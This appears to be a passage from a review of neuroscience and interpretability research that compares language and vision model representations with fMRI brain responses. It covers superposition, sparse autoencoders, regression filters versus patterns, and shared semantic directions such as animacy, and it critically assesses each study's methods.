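E converts the activations into a longer list, with one entry for each candidate feature. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and D turns the result back into activations. Training adjusts E and D to make ŷ as close as possible to y. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent a recurring pattern in the data, which people can often describe. Each column of D gives one entry's direction in the original space. In the example with two units, an ideal sparse autoencoder would find the three directions and activate only the second entry for (−0.5, 0.87).

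Superposition could make two systems look different when they represent the same things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give a simple case. If one system has a unit for each feature, and each unit in the other mixes n features equally, the best-matched pairs have a correlation of only 1/√n. With three features per unit, that is 0.58. (The 0.71 in the rotation example is the case of two.)

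To see whether this happens in practice, they trained pairs of tiny networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units, starting from different random weights. The two networks in each pair packed their shared features quite differently. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the recovered features instead of the units. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because networks that small had few features in common.

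The results for full-sized image classifiers were more mixed. Unpacking raised the score between two networks of the same design in the deeper layers but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Unpacked features also predicted fMRI responses to pictures better in a regression, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. Longon and colleagues suggest that the recovered features are more like the brain's, but acknowledge that the sparse autoencoder might be building new features instead of recovering old ones. The autoencoder sets most entries to zero, so its output isn't a linear function of the activations. A regression on that output can therefore fit patterns that a regression on the activations can't, whether or not the network had packed anything.

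Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that packing also lowers scores from RSA and linear regression. A linear map can undo a rotation, but it can't unpack three features from two units. They write each system's activations as y = Az, where z lists n features and A packs them into m units. If both systems have the same features, the RSA score approaches

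Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²)), where G = A′A

Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and each G lists how much each pair of features overlaps in that system. The features themselves no longer appear in the formula. If the two systems pack their features at random and independently, the score is about m/(m + n), so two systems that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units each would score only about 0.09.

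In their simulations, two systems with only some features in common could score higher than two with identical features, if the second pair packed them more tightly. A low RSA score between a brain and a language model might therefore reflect different packing, different features or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues suggest that packing may also help explain why larger models look more alike, since they have more room and so don't need to pack features as tightly.

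The figure of 0.09 is close to a worst case. It applies when the features are uncorrelated and the two packings are unrelated, but real features tend to occur together, and the rotation experiments suggest that trained models' packings are slightly alike. Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of real vision models and found that one model's unpacked features usually predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. But they had trained the sparse autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's, so this result was likely even without superposition. The simulations, where the true features are known, are better evidence.

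Superposition might also explain why de Varda and colleagues found axes that were only partly canonical, since a model that has to store many thousands of features can't have a separate axis for each. A single rotation could line up a model's axes with all 23 named features they tested nearly as well as separate rotations could. That isn't surprising, because even a small model has hundreds of axes.

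### What a voxel can say about axes

So far, voxels have served as the brain's axes. If the brain has axes in the same sense as a model, the obvious candidates are its neurons, and each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of them. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* treats a voxel's signal as a weighted average of the activity in and around it, because blood-oxygen changes spread beyond the neurons that cause them. De Varda and colleagues' data were even blurrier, because processing had smoothed each image over about 4 mm.

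Averages like these can't show what single neurons respond to. Suppose a voxel responds equally to *dog* and *hammer*. Half of its neurons might respond only to dogs and the other half only to hammers, or every neuron might respond a little to both. The neurons' axes separate the two concepts only in the first case, but the voxel's response is the same in both. *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging* notes that different changes in neurons can produce identical changes in a voxel, and suggests combining fMRI with recordings from single neurons. Better scanners would help only partly, because Olman notes that even very small voxels mix different signals.

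A voxel can still have a meaningful preference if neurons with similar preferences sit close together, as they do in the areas that respond most to faces or places. The rotation test on voxels therefore partly tests how the cortex is laid out. If the language models' axes had failed the test, the brain's neurons might still have had matching axes, hidden by averaging within voxels. Since the models' axes passed, voxels can't be completely random mixtures with respect to the models' units, although a few strong signals, such as sentence length, might be enough for the axes to pass.

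Evidence from vision suggests that brains share the layout only at a coarse scale. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* looked for patterns of response that recur from person to person. Only about the ten strongest appeared in the same places in different brains. The researchers found the many weaker ones only by rotating each person's data separately, though they note that better anatomical alignment might reveal more of them without rotation. If most of the patterns people share appear only after a rotation, there is little reason to expect a language model's units to match people's voxels without one.

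Separating the brain's features with a sparse autoencoder would avoid relying on voxels as axes, but Longon and colleagues consider this impractical with the amount of fMRI data available. A shared concept direction also doesn't have to lie along an axis in either system. Being alive could correspond to a mixture of 50 units in a language model and a mixture of 300 voxels in a brain, and still be the same property in both. The rotation test would miss this because it compares one unit with one voxel at a time.

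## Testing named directions: animacy, analogies and shared semantic dimensions

To test whether brains and models share a direction for animacy, researchers first have to find that direction in each system, whatever combination of voxels or model units it involves. Regression weights are an obvious place to look, but they are easy to misread.

### Directions, filters and patterns

An encoding model gives each voxel one weight per embedding dimension. With 300 dimensions, a voxel has 300 weights, which mark a direction in the same space as the word embeddings. The predicted response to a word depends on how far along that direction the word lies. If a voxel's weights point towards *mother* and *friend* and away from *gravel*, the model predicts a stronger response to words about people. The fitted direction is only an estimate, because the penalty and correlated properties can both change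 it, as in the earlier example of fur and being alive.

A decoding model for one property gives each voxel a single weight, and these weights form a brain image. It is tempting to read this image as the brain's pattern for the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this is a mistake. In one of their examples, a signal of interest affects only one of two channels, while a disturbance such as the heartbeat affects both. Here is a version with numbers:

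| Word | Being alive | Heartbeat | Voxel 1 (sum of both) | Voxel 2 (heartbeat only) | Voxel 1 − voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| hammer | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| saw | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The best decoding model subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although voxel 2's response has nothing to do with being alive. Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter because they extract a signal and cancel out everything else. A pattern lists how much each voxel's response changes with the property, and here the pattern is (1, 0).

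A filter w can be turned into a pattern a with

a = Σw / v

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the voxels, and v is the variance of the decoded values. In the table, voxel 1 has a variance of 5, voxel 2 has a variance of 4, their covariance is 4, and v is 1. The pattern is therefore (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), as it should be. A filter is proportional to its pattern only if the voxels vary independently, which Haufe and colleagues say almost never happens in real brain data. They imagine a surgeon who uses a decoding model's weights to decide which tissue to spare. The surgeon might protect voxel 2 for no reason and, in other cases, cut through tissue that carries the signal but has a small weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) likewise warn that decoding models can't generally be read as models of how the brain processes information.

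Encoding models avoid this problem for voxels because they fit a separate regression for each one. But embedding dimensions are correlated, so a voxel's weight on one dimension may only be cancelling out part of another dimension's contribution.

### Four dimensions shared by seven listeners

Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, used voxel weights to look for directions shared across people. Seven people, including two of the authors, listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories, ten in all, from a radio programme. The team represented each word by how often it occurs within 15 words of each of 985 common words, such as *above*, *worry* and *mother*.

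They fitted a ridge regression for each voxel, using the same penalty for every voxel so that the weights would be comparable. They also included word rate and the sounds of speech in the regression, then discarded the weights for those features. This precaution is useful because word rate can explain a lot of the response in story data. The models predicted responses to a new ten-minute story across large parts of the cortex.

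Next, the researchers took the 10,000 best-predicted voxels from each person and applied principal component analysis to their weights. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It produced 985 directions, ordered by how much of the variation between voxels each explained.

Some of these directions would look alike in different people even if their brains had nothing in common, because everyone heard the same stories and ridge regression shrinks weights along directions in which the stories' words hardly vary. So for each listener, Huth and colleagues compared the directions found from the other six listeners' voxel weights with the directions along which the stories' own word features varied most. If the other listeners' directions explained more of the variation in a person's weights, the stories alone could not account for the similarity.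 At least four directions passed this test in six of the seven people, and three passed in the other.

The strongest direction runs from words about people, emotions and violence to words about touch, places and numbers. The next strongest seems to separate perceptual words, such as colours, from words about time, work and mental states. The researchers found the other two hard to interpret.

This is good evidence that people share some directions of meaning, and that word counts from text can express them. It is weaker evidence for any particular named direction, because the researchers chose the labels after seeing the words. Principal components also have to be perpendicular, but there is no reason to expect the properties a brain represents to be perpendicular too. If being social and being emotional are separate but correlated properties, the analysis may return their average and their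 difference instead. The finding therefore supports a four-dimensional space that people share, which many different sets of axes could describe.

The ten stories may also have had quirks that affected every listener in the same way. For example, passages about people might be more gripping than passages about places. Huth and colleagues found that adding predictors for physiological and emotional factors made no difference to the semantic models, which is somewhat reassuring.

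The directions appeared in similar places in different people. An atlas fitted to all seven listeners explained 37% to 47% of the variation in their individual maps, leaving more than half unexplained. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes maps of meaning as less consistent between people than sensory and motor maps, so it transfers encoding models to a new person by learning a conversion between two people's brains from stories both have heard.

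### Subtracting one word from another

A direction can also come from the difference between two words' vectors. In word2vec, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*, so the difference between *man* and *king* is similar to the difference between *woman* and *queen*. If the brain has similar regularities, a relation between words might correspond to a consistent change in brain activity.

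Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, looked for such changes with an encoding model. They scanned 19 people listening to different stories, for a total of 11 hours including repeats, and used word2vec to fit one model to everyone's data. The model predicted average responses to a new story in several regions. The researchers then took pairs of words with a known relation, such as *hand* and *finger*, subtracted one vector from the other, and used the model to convert the difference into a brain image.

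Across 178 pairs of a whole and its part, going from part to whole raised predicted activity in the default mode network and lowered it in the frontoparietal network, which is involved in attention. Other relations, such as a class and its members (*color* and *green*), gave different patterns of predicted activity. Relations that work equally well in both directions, such as *hot* and *cold*, gave few or no significant voxels. This is to be expected, because these pairs have no correct order and swapping the words reverses the difference between them.

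However, nobody in the scanner was comparing wholes with parts. The brain images are predictions from a linear encoding model, which would turn any set of similar differences between word vectors into a set of similar images, even if it were fitted to random noise. The consistency across the 178 pairs therefore mostly reflects word2vec, and the brain data affect only which voxels show it. Zhang and colleagues say their predictions still need to be checked against experimental data.

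The direction may reflect some broader property on which the paired words happen to differ, rather than the relation between parts and wholes. Words for wholes tend to be more abstract, and the researchers suggest that the default mode network responds to abstraction. The relation between *coach* and *player* also gave a similar image, although neither is part of the other.

### Analogies in measured brain activity

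Wu, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Analogy-Related Information Can be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction*, added and subtracted measured fMRI responses directly, without an embedding or a fitted map. They used 45 words: a person, a place and a tool for each of 15 themes. For example, the repair theme had *mechanic*, *garage* and *wrench*, and the teaching theme had *teacher*, *school* and *chalk*. Thirteen people saw each word about six times and pictured what it meant, without knowing that the study was about analogies.

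To predict the brain response to *wrench*, the researchers calculated

mechanic + chalk − teacher

They then ranked the real responses to the other words by their correlation with the result, leaving out the three words used in the sum. There are 1,260 such analogies. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance.

| What the predicted response had to match | Average rank |
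|---|---|
| The right word, among all 42 candidates | 0.525 |
| The right category (person, place or tool) | 0.548 |
| The right theme | 0.517 |
| The right word, among words in its category | 0.515 |
| The right word, against the remaining word from its theme | 0.517 |

All five were significantly above chance, but only slightly. A rank of 0.525 puts the right word in about 20th or 21st place out of 42, one place better than guessing. The result for themes was significant only when the team used 200 voxels or fewer.

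The separate tests are included because a brain that represented only categories could do well on the first one. The sum would then reduce to person + tool − person = tool, which is closer to *wrench* than to any person or place, and the average rank would be about 0.66. The test within categories rules out this explanation, though its score is the lowest of the five.

The category score could partly reflect word length and frequency. The tool words averaged 5.9 letters and the person words 7.4, and the tool words were about a quarter as common as the others. A direction from people to tools might therefore partly be a direction from long words to short ones, or from common words to rare ones.

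It is also unclear how much the subtraction contributes. *Chalk* already resembles *wrench* because both are tools, and *mechanic* resembles it because both concern repairs. Adding the responses to *mechanic* and *chalk* might therefore predict the response to *wrench* nearly as well without subtracting *teacher*. Comparing this sum with *mechanic* + *chalk* − *teacher* would show whether the difference between *teacher* and *chalk* also holds between *mechanic* and *wrench*. The study is weak but direct evidence that some differences between concepts are consistent in the brain. It doesn't compare them with the differences in a language model, so it doesn't show that the two match.

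### Do brains and networks change in the same way?

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, compares changes in brain responses with changes in an artificial network's activations. If going from a picture of a hammer to a picture of a dog changes both, a map from the brain to the network should turn the brain's change into the network's.

The study uses fMRI responses from five people looking at pictures, three vision networks, and three outside embeddings that define the changes to test. One of these embeddings comes from people's captions, one from a network trained on images alone (DINOv2), and one from a network tuned to people's judgments of which images look alike (DreamSim). The calculation has four steps:

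1. Find the direction for a property, such as being alive, in the outside embedding, and measure how far two pictures differ along it.
2. Use two regressions to predict how this difference should change the brain response (b) and the network's activations (m).
3. Translate b into a change in the network, using a linear map T fitted to responses to single pictures.
4. Compare the result with m.

The score is the average mismatch, divided by the average mismatch when the pairs are shuffled:

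ratio = mean ‖T(b) − m‖ / mean ‖T(b) − m‖ with shuffled pairs

Kamitani also calculates it in the opposite direction, from network to brain, and averages the two values. A value of 0 means that the two systems change in exactly the same way, and 1 means that they match no better than shuffled pairs.

Suppose every change along the direction is either 1 or −1, and translating the brain's change always gives 80% of the network's change. The mismatch is 0.2 for every pair. After shuffling, half the pairs have matching signs and a mismatch of 0.2, while the others have opposite signs and a mismatch of 1.8. The average mismatch after shuffling is 1, so the ratio is 0.2. If the translated change were at right angles to the network's change and equally long, shuffling would not affect the mismatch, so the ratio would be 1.

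The regressions used 1,200 pictures from 150 categories. Kamitani then took 50 pictures from other categories and calculated the ratio for all 2,450 ordered pairs of them. The table gives averages over people, networks, layers and brain regions. The last column uses only DreamSim.

| Property | Average of the three embeddings | DreamSim only |
|---|---|---|
| Being alive (animacy) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
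| Richness of texture | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fine detail | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Brightness | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Curved edges | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Real-life size | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Can be walked into | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Can be held | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Can be ridden | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Made of metal | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Made of natural material | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The first six are the study's main properties, and animacy had the lowest ratio of the six in all five people. Most of the properties concerning material and use had ratios of about 0.73, so animacy's low ratio isn't just a result of its being a high-level property. An exception is the property of being a place a person could walk into, which had a ratio of 0.48.

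Animacy's lead is smaller than the averages suggest. The averages include DINOv2, which could not predict most of these properties in new pictures and so was a poor way to define changes in them. With DreamSim, which could predict all of them to some extent, animacy scored 0.37 and texture 0.40.

The location of the best matches is more convincing, because a general flaw in the ratio wouldn't easily produce it. Animacy matched best between higher visual areas and deeper network layers, while brightness and fine detail matched best between early visual areas and shallower layers. Kamitani fixed the analysis using one person's data and then found the same pattern in the other four people.

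But the ratio uses changes in brain activity that are predicted from the outside embedding, as they were for Zhang and colleagues, so a low ratio means that several fitted maps agree with one another. When the test concerns a single property, every change is a multiple of the same direction. The 50 new pictures affect only the sizes of the changes, so they don't test whether measured responses to new objects follow that direction.

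A ratio below 1 is also weak evidence of agreement on its own. In Kamitani's simulations, networks that lacked a property altogether still scored about 0.57 on it. The figure could differ for real data, but it is hard to know whether scores of 0.6 or 0.7 reflect any agreement.

As a control, Kamitani found a direction for each property separately in the brain and in the network, without an outside embedding. The ratio for animacy rose to 0.83. Kamitani reports the angles for only one person and one network. In that case, the translated brain directions were nearly at right angles to the network's own, with cosines typically below 0.15. Kamitani concludes that both systems need a common reference point, since directions found separately may not represent the same change.

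Another possible explanation is that the separate directions are filters rather than patterns, because they are weights from regressions that predict the property. A brain filter might put a large weight on a voxel only to cancel out noise, and translating that filter into the network as though it were a pattern of activity would give a meaningless direction. Converting both filters into patterns before comparing them would be a fairer test. If the cosine for animacy stayed close to zero, that would be a serious problem for the claim that the brain and the network share the direction.

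### Concepts that several viewers share

Efird, Zylberberg and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and their Negations in the Brain*, didn't choose the properties in advance. For each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, they trained a linear decoding model with a contrastive loss to predict 512-dimensional CLIP vectors from that person's responses to photographs.

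The decoding model gives every voxel a vector of 512 weights. To make a prediction, it multiplies each vector by that voxel's activity and adds up the results. Efird and colleagues treated each voxel's weights as a concept, the direction in which the prediction moves as the voxel becomes more active. They then grouped voxels with similar directions and kept only groups with voxels from at least four of the eight people. They found between 9 and 14 groups, depending on how similar the directions had to be.

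To interpret each group, the researchers looked at new photographs whose decoded vectors lay closest to the group's average direction, and at others closest to its opposite. One group had faces at one end and people whose faces were not visible at the other, so the direction seems to concern faces rather than people in general. Two other groups might both have been labelled "food" without the photographs from the opposite end, but one was apparently driven by colour and the other by shape.

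The method does not use voxel locations, yet the voxels in a group tended to form continuous patches, in similar places in different people. The face group was mostly in areas already known to respond to faces and bodies. This is good evidence that the groups reflect something real.

But these weights also come from a decoding model, so they have the same weakness as other filters. In the two-voxel example, voxel 2 would get a direction pointing away from living things, although it responds only to the heartbeat. Efird and colleagues averaged 50 trained versions of each model, which reduces the effect of randomness in training but doesn't turn filters into patterns. The groups are also shared between people within CLIP's space, so they can't show that the researchers would have found the same directions in CLIP alone.

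### Testing one direction properly

A better test of animacy would use measured responses to pairs of concepts that played no part in finding the direction. Researchers could find the direction in a language model from pairs like *dog* and *hammer*, then use a map fitted to other words to convert it into a direction in fMRI responses. They could then scan people thinking about *oak* and *lamppost*, or *mushroom* and *doorknob*, and check whether the response to the living thing lies further along that direction. With 12 unrelated pairs, guessing would get ten or more right only about 2% of the time.

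The pairs also need to separate being alive from having fur or a face, for example by comparing an oak with a toy dog. If the direction ranks the toy dog as more alive than the oak, it is probably a direction for looking like an animal. The words should also be similar in length and frequency.

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) tests a voxel's label on new stories instead of relying on the words that suggested it. The researchers started with a short description of what the voxel seemed to respond to, and had GPT-4 write stories that fit it. People then listened to the stories in the scanner, to see whether the voxel responded more to the paragraphs written for it. The researchers also checked that the encoding model predicted a strong response to these paragraphs, but this check could favour paragraphs with some other property that the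 model relies on. The test would be stricter if the stories varied one property and kept fixed the others that usually occur with it.

Finally, the animacy direction has to do better than random directions. In 300 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.06, so even a small cosine can look impressive. But real embeddings and activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes large cosines more likely by chance. Directions along which words vary a lot are also easier to predict from brain data, whatever they mean. A fair comparison would therefore use random directions along which the words vary as much as they do along the animacy direction. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a cosine of 0.1 between a brain's animacy direction and a network's reflects weak agreement or chance.

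## Predicting voxels from a model's sparse features

A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of candidate directions, or features, in a language model's activations without using any brain data. Many of them have a recognisable meaning, so researchers can test for concepts such as animacy without having to think of each one first. In 2026, two teams used such features in place of the raw activations and looked at which features predicted which voxels.

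Zeng and Gallant (2025) had already tried something similar with word embeddings in *Disentangling Superpositions*. They point out that when an embedding represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a voxel's weights can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has directions for time at (1, 0), space at (0, 1) and number at (0.7, 0.7). A voxel with weights of (0.7, 0.7) might respond to number, or equally to time and space, and the predictions would be the same in both cases.

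Zeng and Gallant converted each embedding into a longer list of values, one for each "concept atom", with most values zero and none negative. Number has its own entry in this list, separate from time and space. On fMRI data from people listening to stories, the lists predicted responses as well as ordinary embeddings did, and the researchers could use them to separate the overlapping brain maps for time, space and number.

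### Two hundred sentences and 32,000 features

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) applied the idea to a language model's activations in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used fMRI responses from eight people who listened to 200 varied sentences in a 7-tesla scanner (the usual strength is 3 tesla). They ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to convert its layer-12 activations into 32,768 features.

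The autoencoder is a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary autoencoder only has to reconstruct the activations from all its features together. A Matryoshka autoencoder also has to do so from the first 128 features alone, from the first 512, and so on. Apart from any penalty for using too many features, training minimises

‖y − ŷ₁₂₈‖² + ‖y − ŷ₅₁₂‖² + ‖y − ŷ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖y − ŷ₈₁₉₂‖² + ‖y − ŷ₃₂₇₆₈‖²

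where y is the list of activations and ŷ₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 features. Those 128 features affect every term, so they come to represent whatever is useful across most texts, and the later ones fill in details. An early feature might respond to places in general and a late one only to lighthouses.

Lepori and colleagues also included the sentence's average surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its words are, in nearly every regression. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word in its context, so a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Parts of the brain respond more to sentences that are hard to process, so without surprisal in the regression, a feature might seem to predict brain responses because of its meaning when it only tends to be active in difficult sentences.

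For each voxel, the researchers kept the 8,000 features most strongly related to its responses and then used lasso to choose among them. Lasso finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Fw‖² + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where y now stands for the voxel's responses, F holds the features, and α sets the size of the penalty. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so it shrinks small weights but almost never removes them. Suppose two uncorrelated features would get weights of 3 and 0.4 without a penalty. A ridge penalty might halve them to 1.5 and 0.2. A lasso penalty might instead subtract 0.5 from each, which leaves 2.5 for the first and drops the second altogether. Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, so the team refitted the chosen features with ridge regression. When they measured accuracy, they repeated all of this without the test sentences.

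Lasso kept about 18 sparse features per voxel on average, and these predicted responses about as well as the raw activations did. It kept a similar number of raw activations, so using sparse features didn't make the regression much smaller. Their advantage is that people can interpret them.

### Scenery, emotions and people

To check that the interpretations make sense, Lepori and colleagues started with voxels that earlier work had described. That work found two main patterns in how voxels respond to these sentences. One separates hard-to-process sentences from easy ones, and the other separates abstract content from concrete. For each person, the team took the 20 voxels that best followed each end of each pattern, which gave 160 voxels for each end.

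In 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, the regression selected a feature for scenery and gave it a negative weight, so these voxels respond less to sentences about places. In 144 of them, it gave a positive weight to a feature for emotions. Both results fit the "abstract" label well. But the team picked these voxels because they respond alike to the same 200 sentences, so the 156 matching results are closer to one finding in eight people than to separate findings.

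A feature for people taking part in events had a negative weight in the abstract voxels but did not reliably predict the concrete ones. This suggests that a feature that suppresses one group of voxels doesn't necessarily drive the other, which was not visible in the two-ended patterns.

The researchers also looked at 160 "ghost" voxels, which respond consistently to language but follow neither pattern. Most were hard to predict from any features. To find groups with something in common, the team chose features for one voxel and tested whether the same features, with the same signs, could predict each of the others. One group of 32 voxels stood out, and its ten characteristic features included relationships and emotions, people doing concrete things, and pronouns.

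They searched 1,490 more ghost voxels for the same ten-feature profile, this time leaving surprisal out of the regressions, and the ten features predicted 275 of them well. In five of the eight people, 178 of the well-predicted voxels also matched the original signs on at least seven of the ten features. About 80% of these 178 were in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that other researchers have linked to thinking about what people believe and want, compared with 23% of the well-predicted voxels that did not match the signs.

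The location is the best evidence that the profile means something, because the search did not use location. Processing difficulty is an unlikely explanation, since ghost voxels don't show the pattern that difficulty would produce. But all the voxels' responses were measured on the same 200 sentences, and sentences about people may differ from the rest in some other way that affects this region. Three of the eight people didn't clearly show the profile. Lepori and colleagues also had no separate scan to identify each person's own region for thinking about other minds.

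### When surprisal is enough

The language network has five main regions in the left hemisphere. In one of the frontal regions, the middle frontal gyrus, neither sparse features nor raw activations significantly improved on surprisal alone. Surprisal also predicted the other frontal regions fairly well, whereas features added significantly more in the temporal regions. In two other datasets, one from people reading 1,000 sentences and one from people listening to stories, the middle frontal gyrus again gained the least from features and the anterior temporal region gained the most.

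A good fit in the middle frontal gyrus is weak evidence for shared concepts. A model's activations may predict this region's responses because they reflect how hard a sentence is to process, which a single number can describe.

Features chosen for one voxel in the language network usually helped predict others too. Scores were almost the same within a region (0.51) as between regions (0.50), and somewhat higher within a person (0.61) than between people (0.49). Lepori and colleagues conclude that the regions and, to a large extent, the people share a set of features. This is plausible, but these regressions also included surprisal, which would account for some of the transfer.

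The two features selected most often across the network were the scenery feature and one that responds to sentences with fewer tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input). Every sentence had the same number of words, so a sentence with few tokens has words common enough not to be split. Word frequency can therefore affect the results even with surprisal in the regression, and some of the "shared features" are not concepts in the usual sense.

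### The most general features predict best

The regressions drew heavily on the first 128 features, only 0.4% of the total. Regressions given only those 128 features predicted voxels better than regressions given all the others, which number more than 30,000. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network matches what is most general in the language model, and that most voxels don't represent fine distinctions.

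Many later features were active too rarely to predict anything in 200 sentences, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. Although 76% of the last and largest group never became active, thousands of later features did, and each of the five groups had between 37 and 51 features that were active in at least 50 sentences.

The later set could still be at a disadvantage because it is larger. With 160 training sentences, the best of 8,000 unrelated features would correlate with a voxel at about 0.3 by chance, compared with about 0.2 for the best of 128. Lasso is therefore more likely to pick a useless feature from the larger set. A fairer test would compare the first 128 features with random sets of 128 later features that are active equally often.

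### Sorting features by meaning

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked which kinds of feature account for a language model's fit to the brain. They used fMRI data from eight people, who each listened to 27 stories over about six hours, and included roughly 5,000 voxels per person in the language network. They trained their own sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 features per layer, respectively.

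GPT-4 labelled the features. For each one, it received the 20 tokens that activated the feature most strongly, each with a little context, and put the feature into one of five categories:

- semantic, if the tokens share some meaning, such as fear or physical objects
- syntactic, if they share a grammatical role, such as *who* and *which* introducing a clause
- lexical, if they share a form, such as the endings *-tion* and *-ment*
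- prediction, if the feature's activity correlates above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next word
- other

Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. Guo and colleagues report that the students relabelled 11% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic, although the breakdown in the paper gives 18%. Strong activations also show only part of what a feature does. A feature labelled "fear" may be weakly active in many sentences that have nothing to do with fear.

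The researchers fitted ridge regressions to each category and tested them on whole stories not used in the fitting. These are the average correlations for layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, where the fit was best:

| Features used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.310 |
| All sparse features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |
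| Random features, as many as the semantic ones | 0.198 |
| Everything except semantic features | 0.189 |
| Syntactic features only | 0.127 |
| Prediction features only | 0.087 |
| Lexical features only | 0.019 |

Guo and colleagues say that semantic features recover 94% of peak performance, where the peak is the 0.304 reached with all sparse features. The semantic features recover 92% of the peak for raw activations, and they explain 88% as much variance as all the sparse features.

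The random baselines test whether the semantic features predict well simply because there are many of them (41% of all features). The first baseline draws random features until their total variance matches that of the semantic ones, and the second draws the same number of features. Both scored far lower than the semantic features, so the size of the semantic set doesn't explain its score. Still, the non-semantic features alone reached 62% of the full score, so much of the information that predicts brain responses must be available from more than one kind of feature.

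The team also tried activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations and measuring what changes. They replaced each semantic feature with its average value, so that it no longer varied with the text, and applied the encoding model again. The variance explained fell by 0.14, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for random features and 0.02 for syntactic ones.

The drop of 0.14 is puzzling because the full model explained only 0.092 of the variance. The drop could be larger than this if the damaged model predicted worse than a constant guess, but Guo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also refitted the regression after removing the semantic features, which gave a correlation of 0.194. This result is easier to interpret because, without refitting, a regression that relied on the removed features will fail even if other features could replace them.

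Patching usually tests whether a language model relies on a feature by checking whether the model's output changes. Here the researchers checked whether predictions of brain responses changed, and the regression making those predictions took its input from the same layer they had altered. The test therefore shows what the regression depends on, but not whether GPT-2 XL or the brain uses these features. Guo and colleagues call it evidence "consistent with" a causal role and acknowledge that using average values is coarse.

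### The start and end of each story

Holding out whole stories prevents leakage between neighbouring moments, but it doesn't remove a pattern that recurs in every story. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, found such a pattern in recordings from the same series. They had an AI agent write features by hand to predict one listener's brain responses. The score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 when the agent added features for each word's position in the story. Position features alone scored about 0.090, more than the 0.079 for GPT-2 XL.

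The average response starts abnormally high in each scan and ends abnormally low, whatever the story is about. Semantic features could pick up this pattern if, for example, storytellers tend to describe places and introduce people at the start. Mehta and colleagues recommend removing about 80 seconds from both ends of every scan, in both training and testing. Guo and colleagues don't report doing this, though they did filter out slow drifts. Lepori and colleagues were more careful in their own test on stories, leaving the first 100 seconds out of both feature selection and scoring.

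### Predicting the layout

Guo and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of meaning predict different brain regions. Before looking at their results, they used three earlier lines of research, including the semantic maps of Huth and colleagues, to list which kinds of meaning they expected to pair with which regions. They counted a pairing as expected if at least two of the three supported it.

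| Kind of meaning | Regions expected to respond most |
|---|---|
| Concrete things and living beings | Posterior temporal, angular gyrus |
| Events | Posterior temporal, inferior frontal |
| Emotions | Anterior temporal, dorsomedial prefrontal |
| Social life and mental states | Inferior frontal, anterior temporal |
| Places | Angular gyrus, posterior temporal |

Five kinds of meaning and five regions make 25 possible pairings, ten of them expected. The researchers measured how well each kind of feature predicted each region, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the expectations. The highest possible correlation is about 0.85, because each expectation is only a yes or a no. A correlation of 0.72 means that an expected pairing scored higher than an unexpected one about 92% of the time.

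Some regions are easier to predict than others, and this raises the correlation a little. The posterior temporal region has both the most expected pairings and the best overall fit. But if the scores reflected only differences between regions, the correlation would be about 0.23, not 0.72. Differences between kinds of meaning can't contribute, because every kind has exactly two expected regions. Most of the correlation must therefore come from the particular pairings of region and meaning.

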